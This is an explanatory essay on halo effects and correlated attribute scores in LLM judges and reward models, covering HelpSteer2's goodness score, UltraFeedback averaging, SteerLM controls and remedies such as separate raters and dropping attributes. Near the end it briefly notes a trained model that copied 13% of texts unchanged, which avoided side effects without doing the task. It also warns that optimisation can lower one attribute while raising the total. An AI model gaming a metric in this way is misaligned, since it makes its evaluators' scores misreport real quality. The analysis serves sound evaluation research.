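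Anyone with the individual annotators' ratings can check these estimates. If the estimates are right, helpfulness and correctness scores should have a correlation of 0.85 to 0.95 when both come from the same annotator, and 0.74 to 0.79 when they come from different annotators. A much lower correlation between different annotators' scores would mean that halo has a larger effect than estimated here.

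### Twelve language models as essay raters

Language models that act as raters, usually called judges, can show halo too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in an audit with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times, each time giving a score for each of the five official competencies in a single call.

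Good writers tend to do well on every competency, so the raw correlations between competencies, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges, say little about halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay and the strictness of the judge:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{category }k)}{P(\text{category }k-1)}=\theta_{\text{essay}}-\alpha_{\text{judge}}-\delta_{\text{competency}}-\rho_{\text{repeat}}-\tau_k$$

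Here $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha$ the judge's severity and $\delta$ the difficulty of the competency. The term $\rho$ allows for differences between the three repeats, and $\tau_k$ sets how hard it is to reach score category $k$. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's standardised residuals for different competencies. It is high when a judge who scores an essay above the model's prediction on one competency tends to do the same on the other four.

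The mean halo figure was 0.26. Individual judges ranged from 0.15, for two versions of Claude Sonnet, to 0.49, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so the choice of judge makes a large difference. The model has a separate term for severity, so a judge doesn't get a high halo figure just for being strict. But like Campbell and Fiske's test, the statistic can't detect halo shared by the whole panel, because a shared impression becomes part of the essay's estimated quality.

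The comparison with people came out differently depending on how Sunkavalli made it. The planned version used trained raters' scores on two sets of English essays. Residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of one set and 0.26 for the other, with an average of 0.148. The judges' mean on the Portuguese essays was higher by more than 0.10, the margin fixed in advance, though only by a further 0.016. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set:

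| English essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now the human raters mostly showed more halo than the judges, partly because the essays and criteria finally matched. But the human halo estimates had also changed, even though the human scores had not. Estimates for the same raters rose from 0.00–0.26 when the model contained only people to 0.36–0.59 when it included the judges.

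A likely explanation is that the model estimates essay quality from whichever raters it includes. With only two people in it, an opinion they shared counted as quality. Adding 11 judges moved the estimate towards the judges' view. When both people then disagreed with the judges about an essay, their residuals rose or fell together on every trait. If this explanation is right, the second comparison is biased in the judges' favour. Sunkavalli, who ran it only after seeing the first result, regards the question as unresolved. Developers should not compare residual halo figures from studies that used different criteria or panels.

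### Verdicts that do not follow from the criteria

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on individual attributes. On Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, four judges compared each response with one from a baseline model. In a single pass, each judge made the comparison, rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

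Feuer and colleagues used regression to predict the verdict from the five ratings, first with a weighted sum and then with squares and products of the ratings added. The added terms explained only two to four percentage points more of the variance in verdicts. Even with them, the share left unexplained was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning on, and about 90% for the same model with reasoning off. Yet the ratings for most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. They conclude that the judges do not apply their rubric and can't tell its criteria apart.

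Both figures look worse than they are. The judges were instructed to decide how much each criterion should count for the task at hand, so a regression with one set of weights for all 500 queries would leave some variance unexplained even if a judge followed the instructions perfectly. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the software also failed to extract 13% to 17% of the scores in the two settings behind these figures, and recorded "no preference" instead.

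The correlations above 0.93 come from a comparison of models that ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022. GPT-4 beats OPT-125m on nearly everything, so much of that correlation would appear even with a perfect judge. The rubric adds some overlap because it includes the guidance that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. These correlations therefore mix real overlap, overlapping definitions and halo in unknown proportions. All four judges are far weaker than current models.

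Still, the regression takes little compute and is worth running on any dataset that includes an overall score. If the attribute scores barely predict the overall score, either the raters care about something the attributes leave out or the scores are mostly noise. In either case, a weighted sum of the attribute scores will be a poor reward.

### Giving each attribute its own raters

Having different raters score each trait is the most direct remedy for halo and also a good test for it. In Lai, Wolfe and Vickers's *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, six groups of raters scored students' responses to one writing prompt. Four groups each scored a single trait, one group scored several traits, and one gave only an overall score. Lai and colleagues found evidence of halo when the same rater scored several traits. But they could distinguish at most two underlying factors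 in the trait scores, so much of the overlap was probably real.

If three annotators score each response on five attributes, giving each attribute its own three annotators raises the number of readings per response from three to fifteen. A developer can limit the extra reading to a sample of responses. With 400 responses, the standard error of a correlation of 0.4 is about 0.04, easily small enough to tell 0.40 from 0.10. If the dataset already includes individual annotators' scores, the developer can correlate one annotator's correctness scores with another's coherence scores without any new readings.

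Both versions need the correction for noise, because a low correlation between different annotators may only mean that they are unreliable. Neither version removes a bias that annotators share. For example, an annotator asked to rate only correctness still reads the prose, and may trust a fluent answer more than a clumsy one.

### Asking a judge about one attribute at a time

When the rater is a language model, the equivalent is to make a separate call for each attribute. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method and cites Thorndike's work on halo among its reasons. Sunkavalli tried it with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

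Some of that fall in correlation may not be a real improvement. When a judge writes five scores in one call, a random error in the first can carry over to the rest. Separate calls make the random errors independent, which lowers the correlation even if the judge is no better at telling the competencies apart.

Separate calls can also make the scores less accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compared the two methods across twelve models using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every type of verdict equally. Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by an average of 3.0 points when the judges had to explain their verdicts, but by only 0.2 points when they didn't. A developer who wants separate scores should probably ask for them without explanations and check them against human labels.

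The extra calls cost little. Sunkavalli's whole audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Switching methods partway through a dataset is riskier. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time largely preserved the ranking of the models but dramatically changed the absolute scores, so scores from the two methods need recalibration before they go into the same training set.

A separate call doesn't stop the judge from forming an overall impression, however, since it still reads the whole response.

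### Editing one attribute and watching the others

That remaining halo shows up when an edit changes one quality of a response and the judge's scores for other qualities also change. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 types of edit to 1,000 short texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases. Human annotators checked a sample to establish which qualities each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited versions on one quality at a time.

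One edit reversed a fact from the source document but left the grammar intact. On a five-point scale, the score for avoiding contradictions fell by 3.68 points, as it should have, but the scores for grammar and simplicity also fell, by 2.78 and 2.54. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 and the coherence score by 1.16. GPT-4 was even more prone than GPT-3.5 to lowering scores on criteria the edit didn't target. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Newer judges may do better, but a developer would need to run a similar test to know.

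The test has to include edits that should change the score, because a judge that never reacts to anything would pass a test for halo. Reordering sentences, for example, hardly changed GPT-3.5's coherence score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges deciding whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence respond to small edits that alter either the claim's strength or scope, or only its presentation. Seven judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the presentation edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

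Good edits take a lot of work to make. Chen and colleagues' automatic checks discarded 24% of the pairs, and three people then labelled each of the remaining 478. According to the majority, 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim did so in the intended direction. Of the 190 edits meant to leave the claim unchanged, only 96 were usable.

The edits to length all failed, which makes verbosity hard to isolate. The language model that wrote them padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In one batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67%. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still couldn't agree on whether a more precise description changes the claim. It may be impossible to make many responses longer without changing how informative they are.

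Edits can't distinguish overlap from halo for every pair of attributes either. Adding a factual error to a response should lower its helpfulness as well as its correctness, so a drop in both scores isn't evidence of halo. The method works better for coherence and correctness, because an editor can scramble the sentences without changing the facts. Even then, it shows only that a rater is biased. To measure how much of a dataset's correlation the bias explains, a developer still has to collect scores for the original responses from separate raters.

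## How overlap distorts weighted sums and user controls

When attributes overlap, an attribute's influence on a weighted sum can differ a good deal from its weight in the formula, whether the overlap is real or comes from halo. A developer can calculate the difference from the weights, standard deviations and correlations. Overlap also limits models that take attribute scores as instructions, because some combinations of scores rarely occur in the training data.

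### The effective weight of an attribute

Take a weighted sum $S = w_1a_1 + \dots + w_ka_k$. The variance of $S$ is its covariance with itself, and covariances add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i w_i a_i,\;S\Big)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,S)$$

Dividing each term by $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ gives $k$ shares that add up to 1. The share that belongs to attribute $i$ is its effective weight:

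$$e_i=\frac{w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}=\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}w_iw_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

An attribute can therefore gain influence by varying a lot (the term in $\sigma_i^2$) or by correlating with the other attributes (the terms in $\rho_{ij}$). An attribute that correlates negatively with most of the others can have a negative effective weight despite a positive written weight. Effective weights differ from written ones even without overlap. For uncorrelated attributes with equal spreads, effective weights are proportional to the squares of the written weights, so written weights of 2 and 1 become effective weights of 80% and 20%.

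Differences in spread between rewards can outweigh all other effects on their sum. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Four sampled responses have three rewards each, and the third reward has a much larger scale. Its variance is 91% of the variance of the sum, and its effective weight, which includes its covariances with the other two, is 93%.

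Putting every reward on the same scale before adding, as *GDPO* (2026) does within each group of responses, leaves the correlations in place. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can also magnify trivial differences. In that paper's experiments, the length reward of acceptable responses could only lie between 0.61 and about 0.76, but rescaling within a group gave it the same spread as any other reward.

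Olaleye and colleagues also measured how much correlation between rewards contributes to the weighted sum's variance during training. They trained a small language model to write function calls, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. Covariances between rewards made up 34% of the variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. Much of this overlap was deliberate, since the other rewards were zero whenever the accuracy reward was zero. These percentages will differ for sums of helpfulness, correctness and similar attributes.

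A gap between written and effective weights matters if the developer meant the weights to set how much each attribute influences which response wins. But a developer may instead put 0.45 on coherence because one more point of coherence is worth 0.45 units of reward. Correlation doesn't change that value, and Olaleye and colleagues agree that weights meant for the raw rewards need no correction.

Treating each weight as the value of one point on its attribute assumes that the attributes have separate definitions. If one factual error lowers a response's correctness and helpfulness scores by one point each, the weighted sum subtracts both weights for the same error.

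### How a common quality gathers weight

A simple model shows why overlap builds up so quickly. Suppose each score consists of a common quality $g$, multiplied by a loading $\lambda_i$, and a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$a_i=\lambda_i g+u_i$$

The common quality has variance 1, each own part has variance $\psi_i$, and none of these parts correlate with each other. The weighted sum and its variance are then

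$$S=\Big(\sum_i w_i\lambda_i\Big)g+\sum_i w_iu_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(S)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\lambda_i\Big)^2+\sum_i w_i^2\psi_i$$

In the variance of a weighted sum, the loadings on the common quality are added before squaring, while each attribute's own part is squared separately. With equal weights and loadings, doubling the number of attributes that contain the common quality therefore quadruples its contribution to the variance but only doubles the combined contribution of the attributes' own parts.

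For example, suppose several attributes each have a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.8 on the same factor, so that any two of them have a correlation of 0.64. The developer adds one unrelated attribute, safety, also with a variance of 1, and gives every attribute a weight of 1.

| Attributes containing the common quality | Share of variance: common quality | Own part of each such attribute | Safety |
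|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 73% | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 85% | 2% | 5% |

With three overlapping attributes, safety has 13% of the variance. It would have 25% if all four attributes were uncorrelated.

The part unique to each attribute also shrinks as a share of the sum's variance. If correctness is one of the overlapping attributes, its unique part is what distinguishes it from general quality, such as a false date in an otherwise excellent answer. In a sum of five such attributes, that part accounts for only 2% of the variance.

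### NVIDIA's goodness score for HelpSteer2

NVIDIA used a sum of this kind with HelpSteer2. In 2024 Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the dataset and combined three of its heads into what they called a goodness score:

$$S = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness}+0.8\,\text{correctness}+0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

For preference training, they sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the policy to prefer the one with the highest goodness score to the one with the lowest. For reinforcement learning, the reward was the goodness score, standardized using the mean and standard deviation of scores for HelpSteer2 responses.

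The published standard deviations and correlations are almost enough to calculate the effective weights. Only the correlation between correctness and coherence is missing, so the table below uses an assumed value of 0.5.

| | Written weight | Share of written weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 41% | 0.97 |
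| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.27 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 9% | 0.61 |

Coherence has 24% of the written weight but accounts for only about 9% of the variance. The value assumed for the missing correlation makes little difference to this effective weight, which ranges from 7% to 11% across the correlation's possible values of 0.18 to 0.76.

Overlap is only part of the reason, because coherence scores also vary less than the other two. If they varied as much, coherence would account for 18% of the variance. If they kept their narrow spread but helpfulness and correctness were uncorrelated with each other, it would account for 15%. To bring coherence to 24%, a developer would have to raise its written weight from 0.45 to about 1.14.

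The sum also has a correlation of 0.97 with helpfulness alone. If the scores were normally distributed, the two would rank only about 7% of response pairs differently. NVIDIA's first round of preference training used helpfulness alone to choose the better response in each pair.

Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that test whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The weights were not meant to express values, so none of this shows that NVIDIA chose the wrong ones. RewardBench includes mathematics and coding tasks, although HelpSteer2 left out coding prompts. The full search also gave weights to complexity (0.55) and verbosity (−0.4), neither of which is in the goodness score.

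A second search, for a larger reward model with 340 billion parameters, gave weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness and 0.46 for coherence. The helpfulness weight fell by more than half, while the other two hardly changed. But when the two sets of weights are applied to the HelpSteer2 ratings, the resulting sums have a correlation of 0.998. When two attributes are nearly interchangeable, very different weights can fit a benchmark about equally well, so a tuned weight is weak evidence of how much an attribute matters.

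Composite indicators, such as university league tables, have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six such indicators, including the United Nations' Human Development Index. They measured a component's importance by how much of the variance in the total it explains on its own. This often differed greatly from the importance the developers had declared, and correlations between components often made the declared importance impossible to reach with any nonnegative weights.

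HelpSteer2 has the same limit. When the relation is linear, an attribute's importance is its squared correlation with the total. If the total is helpfulness alone, this value is 1 for helpfulness and 0.89 for correctness. So no nonnegative weights on these two attributes can make helpfulness more than 1.12 times as important as correctness.

### UltraFeedback's plain average

UltraFeedback takes a plain average of its four aspect scores and does not tune any weights, so each aspect has a nominal weight of one quarter. Even equal weights depend on how the dataset divides quality into aspects. Truthfulness and honesty are close in meaning, and together they have half the nominal weight. Merging them into one aspect would reduce their combined weight to one third.

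In an average, three mediocre scores can also outweigh one that matters. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asks who sings a particular song in the film *Overboard* and requests a short answer with no surrounding sentence. One of the four responses gives the correct name, LaVern Baker, and scores 2.75. Two wrong answers, both followed by irrelevant text, score 3.25 and 3.0.

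The example does not include the four aspect scores, so the cause is uncertain. Averaging could be responsible, since a wrong answer with 1 for truthfulness and 4 for everything else would average 3.25, while a correct answer with 5 for truthfulness and 2 for everything else would average 2.75. But GPT-4 may have misjudged which answer was true, and then no choice of weights would have helped. The case is also extreme, because Lee and colleagues took it from the 1% of prompts where UltraFeedback's scores agreed least with a measure of similarity to a reference answer by GPT-4o.

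### The case for adding overlapping scores

One good reason statisticians accept overlap is that several noisy measures of the same quality are more accurate together than one alone. Suppose 60% of the variance in each score reflects the true quality and the rest is independent error. A single score then correlates with the quality at 0.77, the sum of two scores at 0.87, and the sum of four at 0.93. Deleting three of the four as redundant would therefore reduce accuracy.

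How much adding overlapping ratings helps depends on their errors. The halo effect gives one annotator's scores a shared error, which adding them does not remove. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings are already averages over three annotators, with an estimated reliability of 0.92. Even if their remaining errors were independent and the two attributes measured exactly the same thing, adding them would only raise the correlation with true quality from 0.96 to 0.98. The benefit should be larger in the original HelpSteer, where each response had a single annotator.

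The exact weights seldom matter much when attributes correlate. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that formulas with equal weights, or even random weights of the right sign, often predicted outcomes better than expert judges did. Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that replacing the best regression weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

The algebra is short. Let $k$ standardised attributes all have correlation $r$ with each other, and let a developer's weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The squared correlation between the developer's sum and the plain average is

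$$\frac{\big(1+(k-1)r\big)/k}{\,r+(1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\,}$$

With weights as unequal as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the developer's sum of four uncorrelated attributes has a correlation of 0.69 with their plain average. This rises to 0.91 when $r$ is 0.5 and to 0.97 when $r$ is 0.8. Similarly, replacing the goodness score's weights with three equal ones gives a sum that has a correlation of 0.998 with the original and would rank only about 2% of pairs differently.

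This argument is strong for its original purpose of predicting outcomes for people or cases like those in the data. It applies equally well to filtering a dataset or ranking a batch of ordinary responses. But it covers only the weights within a correlated group, not an unrelated attribute such as safety, which loses influence with every overlapping attribute a developer adds.

A more recent argument concerns training rather than adding. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, propose a reward model with two outputs on top of the same internal features. One learns an overall score from people's choices between responses. The other learns separate attribute scores from HelpSteer2 ratings. Training minimises the usual squared error on the ratings plus a loss for the choices:

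$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f_c-f_r)\big)$$

Here $f_c$ and $f_r$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, $w_S$ converts features into an overall score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training on the ratings is meant to make the features reflect several kinds of quality, while training on the much more plentiful choices is meant to improve the attribute scores.

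The test prompts came from a different source than the model's training data. In the first test, a policy with two billion parameters was trained against each reward model, and a larger reward model served as the standard of true quality. In the second, the reward models picked the best of up to 405 responses per prompt. Joint training beat every alternative in both tests. Training an overall model and an attribute model separately and adding their scores gave worse results in the second test than using an ordinary overall model alone, because the attribute model was weak and its errors carried over into the total.

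Overlapping attributes seem useful for training a reward model. It is less clear whether they should be included in the weighted sum, because the overall score from joint training did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the attribute ratings correlate positively with the overall score, then the mean attribute score $r_m$ of any response is at least $c\,r_s-\varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the overall score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. This bound doesn't apply to individual attributes, so a response can have a high mean and still score low on correctness. The test could also have missed a loss on one attribute, because it measured true quality with a single overall score.

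### Rare conflicts and hard optimisation

Averages over ordinary responses can hide the effect of weights when the important cases are rare. Under a normal approximation, the response that scores higher on helpfulness scores lower on correctness in about 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Changing the weights matters mostly in those pairs, so it barely affects overall accuracy. But they may include the ones a developer cares about most, such as a persuasive answer with a wrong drug dose paired with a dull one with the right dose.

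For example, suppose one response scores 4 on helpfulness, 1 on correctness and 4 on coherence. Under the annotation guidelines, a 1 on correctness means the response is mostly wrong or incomplete and may contain several false statements. Another response scores 2, 3 and 3, which means it is mostly accurate and contains nothing misleading but only partly meets the request. The mostly wrong response gets the higher goodness score, 5.20 to 5.05.

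The argument also weakens when a policy is heavily optimized for the sum. Under light selection, the correlations in the data predict fairly well how each attribute will change. Picking responses whose total is one standard deviation higher raises each attribute, on average, by a number of standard deviations equal to its correlation with the total. For the goodness score, that is 0.97 for helpfulness, 0.98 for correctness and 0.61 for coherence. Keeping the best of ten responses raises the total by about 1.5 standard deviations, so all three attributes should improve.

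These figures hold only while the policy's responses resemble the rated ones. As training continues, the policy can produce responses in which the attributes no longer rise and fall together, and the written weights then determine which trade-offs raise the reward. The goodness score rises whenever a response gains one point of helpfulness and loses less than 0.81 points of correctness. Few responses in HelpSteer2 show that trade-off, but training reinforces any that the policy produces, so one attribute can fall while the total rises. Olaleye and colleagues cite work by Moskovitz and others in which the correlation between reward models affected the point at which further optimisation began to do harm.

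NVIDIA's own results are suggestive but inconclusive. After reinforcement learning on the goodness score, the policy's rating on MT Bench, which tests general helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although correctness had the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that a shortage of multiple-choice questions in the training prompts caused the drop. A model trained on preferences with the same goodness score scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, so the weighted sum can't be the only cause.

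### SteerLM and requests for unusual combinations

SteerLM, which Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the weighted sum by letting the user choose the attribute scores. As Wang and colleagues describe it, developers first train a model to predict attribute scores and use it to label a large set of existing responses. They then train a language model to reproduce each response when given the prompt and its scores. Finally, they can sample responses from this model, label them and train on them, though the HelpSteer team skipped this step because it brought little improvement. A user can then ask for high correctness and low verbosity, for example.

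The method works only if the training data contain enough responses with the requested combination. How unusual a combination is can be estimated from the published HelpSteer2 figures, if one assumes that the scores are normal and linearly related. Given a correctness score $c$, the expected helpfulness is

$$\hat h=\bar h+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_c}(c-\bar c)$$

and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of $\sigma_h\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For a correctness score of 1, the expected helpfulness is 1.0 and the scatter is 0.42. A request for helpfulness 4 with correctness 1 is therefore about 7 standard deviations away from what the data would lead one to expect.

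| Request | Expected helpfulness | Distance in residual standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 4, correctness 1 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Helpfulness 2, correctness 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Helpfulness 4, coherence 1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness 4, verbosity 0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The largest distances are not literal probabilities, because ratings stop at 0 and 4 and annotators make odd judgments more often than a normal distribution allows. Anyone with the dataset can count the actual cases. The ordering of the distances is still informative. A very short and helpful response is quite ordinary, whereas helpfulness and correctness behave almost like a single control. Few users want a helpful response full of errors, though a teacher might want one as an exercise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of attributes are rarer than others and that a model may do worse on the rarer ones.

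HelpSteer demonstrates control over only two attributes, complexity and verbosity, which are the two least related to helpfulness. Requesting higher verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while requesting higher complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1. The paper does not report whether the other attributes changed at the same time.

Wang and colleagues retrained the model five times, leaving out one attribute each time, and tested the results with a separate measure for each attribute. They treated low perplexity, which means that another language model predicts the text well, as a sign of coherence.

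| Label left out | MT Bench (helpfulness) | TruthfulQA (correctness) | Perplexity (coherence) | Reading grade (complexity) | Characters (verbosity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
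| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

When Wang and colleagues left out an attribute, the measure for that attribute got worse, and they conclude that the model makes effective use of each label. But only reading grade and length fell most when their own label was missing. Helpfulness fell most without the correctness label, and TruthfulQA and perplexity both worsened most without the verbosity label. The labels for helpfulness, correctness and coherence therefore don't seem to act as separate controls. The results for each missing label appear to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

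Wang and colleagues later developed SteerLM 2.0, because the original method did nothing to check that a response had the requested scores. It uses Bayes' rule to define the ideal model:

$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The probability of writing response $y$ to prompt $x$, given requested scores $a$, should be proportional to how likely $y$ is to have those scores times how likely an ordinary model is to write it. NVIDIA samples ten responses per prompt and weights them accordingly. The weights always add up to 1, even if none of the ten comes close to the requested scores, so for a rare combination the model would learn from whichever response came closest. NVIDIA did not test this, since it always requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity, in both training and sampling.

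### Whether changing one attribute moves the others

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements. It tested language models on 2,048 requests to rewrite texts, using four attributes that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of them, in phrases such as "slightly more formal", and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

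They treat a text as a point with one coordinate per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. If the original text is at $z_0$, the request at $z^*$ and the rewritten text at $\hat z$, the steering error is the distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$. They also calculate what share of the model's movement was at right angles to the requested direction:

$$\text{side effect}=\frac{\big\lVert(\hat z-z_0)_{\perp}\big\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

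where $\perp$ marks the part of the movement perpendicular to $z^*-z_0$. A value of 0 means that the text changed only in the requested direction, and 1 means that none of the movement was along it.

The median for Llama-3.3-70B, the best Llama model on this measure, was 0.72. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, the model tended to make it more formal as well. The steering error was 0.40 for requests that matched this tendency and 0.54 for requests that opposed it, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar patterns. The formulas for reading difficulty and formality use different features of a text, so the link does not follow from the definitions.

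Telling the models not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the closest one reduced the error, which shows that the models could produce better responses but seldom did. Doubling the number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.03 each time.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on reading difficulty and formality only, using the distance from the request as a penalty. The mean steering error fell from 0.30 to 0.12. The difference in side effects between requests that followed the usual correlation and those that opposed it fell from 0.114 to 0.005, which they interpret as more independent control of the two attributes. But most of this change came from an increase in side effects, from 0.22 to 0.32, for requests that followed the correlation. Side effects for the opposing requests only fell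 from 0.33 to 0.32. Part of the increase may be because the untrained model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects without doing the task.

These attributes are simpler than helpfulness or correctness, and the models followed written instructions instead of SteerLM's numerical scores. There seems to be no equivalent test for the HelpSteer attributes. A developer could run one by changing one requested score at a time, keeping the prompt and the other requests fixed, and scoring the responses on every attribute. For steering methods in general, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) similarly recommends running the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts at several steering strengths and recording changes in language quality, general ability and safety. For SteerLM, people or a separately trained judge should score the responses, because the reward model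 that labelled the training data could have the same overlap as the controls, and its scores would then hide that overlap.

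## Dropping, merging and grouping attributes

The simplest corrections leave the scores unchanged and adjust which ones enter the weighted sum, or their weights. A developer can drop a near-duplicate, average near-duplicates into one score, group attributes and weight the groups, or lower the weight of any attribute that correlates with the rest. It makes sense to try these in order, because the later ones involve more choices and more estimated quantities.

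### Dropping a near-duplicate

Dropping one of two near-duplicates ends the double counting and leaves one weight fewer to choose. NVIDIA tested an extreme version of this on HelpSteer2. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, both starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, was as follows:

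| Category | All five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

The helpfulness-only model matched the five-attribute model, and its overall lead of 0.6 points means little. It got eight more of the 358 Chat pairs right but six fewer of the 456 Chat-Hard pairs, where the choice is between a good response and a great one. Wang and colleagues add that the helpfulness-only model is easier to train and use because it produces a single reward and needs no attribute weights.

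Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model handles rare conflicts, such as the earlier persuasive answer with a wrong drug dose. Suppose one response in 100 is like this, scoring 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, and each of the others gets the same score for both. With the spread of scores in HelpSteer2, the correlation between the two attributes would be about 0.95, slightly above the actual 0.94. Dropping correctness would still remove the only score that reflects the wrong dose.

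Before dropping one of two correlated attributes, a developer should sort the responses by the gap between the two scores and read those with the largest gaps. If the gaps look like rating errors, dropping the attribute loses little. If the responses share a recognisable fault, the developer should keep the attribute or define a narrower one for that fault. It is also worth keeping the dropped attribute's reward head and recording its predicted scores during training. If those scores fall while the reward rises, dropping the attribute was probably a mistake.

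Rubric criteria are also candidates for dropping, because language models often write several overlapping criteria for one prompt. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found at least seven criteria in most examples from existing rubric data. When they masked one to three criteria at random in the training examples and retrained a reward model, its accuracy was between 95.23% and 95.70%, compared with 95.65% with every criterion in place. They conclude that many of the criteria are redundant.

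That may be true, but the reward model also receives both responses, and it may pick the better one without much help from the criteria. Masking would then make little difference even if every criterion were distinct. Random masking also leaves each kind of criterion in most of the training examples, so it doesn't show what happens when one kind is removed from all of them.

Developers who generate rubrics can remove duplicate criteria before training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model splits any criterion that applies to more than two of the sampled responses. A filter then discards redundant criteria, and the cycle repeats until the model finds few new ones.

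### Averaging near-duplicates into one score

Averaging keeps all the ratings, which reduces their random error. It also loses less information than dropping does in the medical example, where the answer with the wrong dose would average 2 instead of getting a 4. But a response that is mediocre on both attributes also averages 2, so the two get the same reward.

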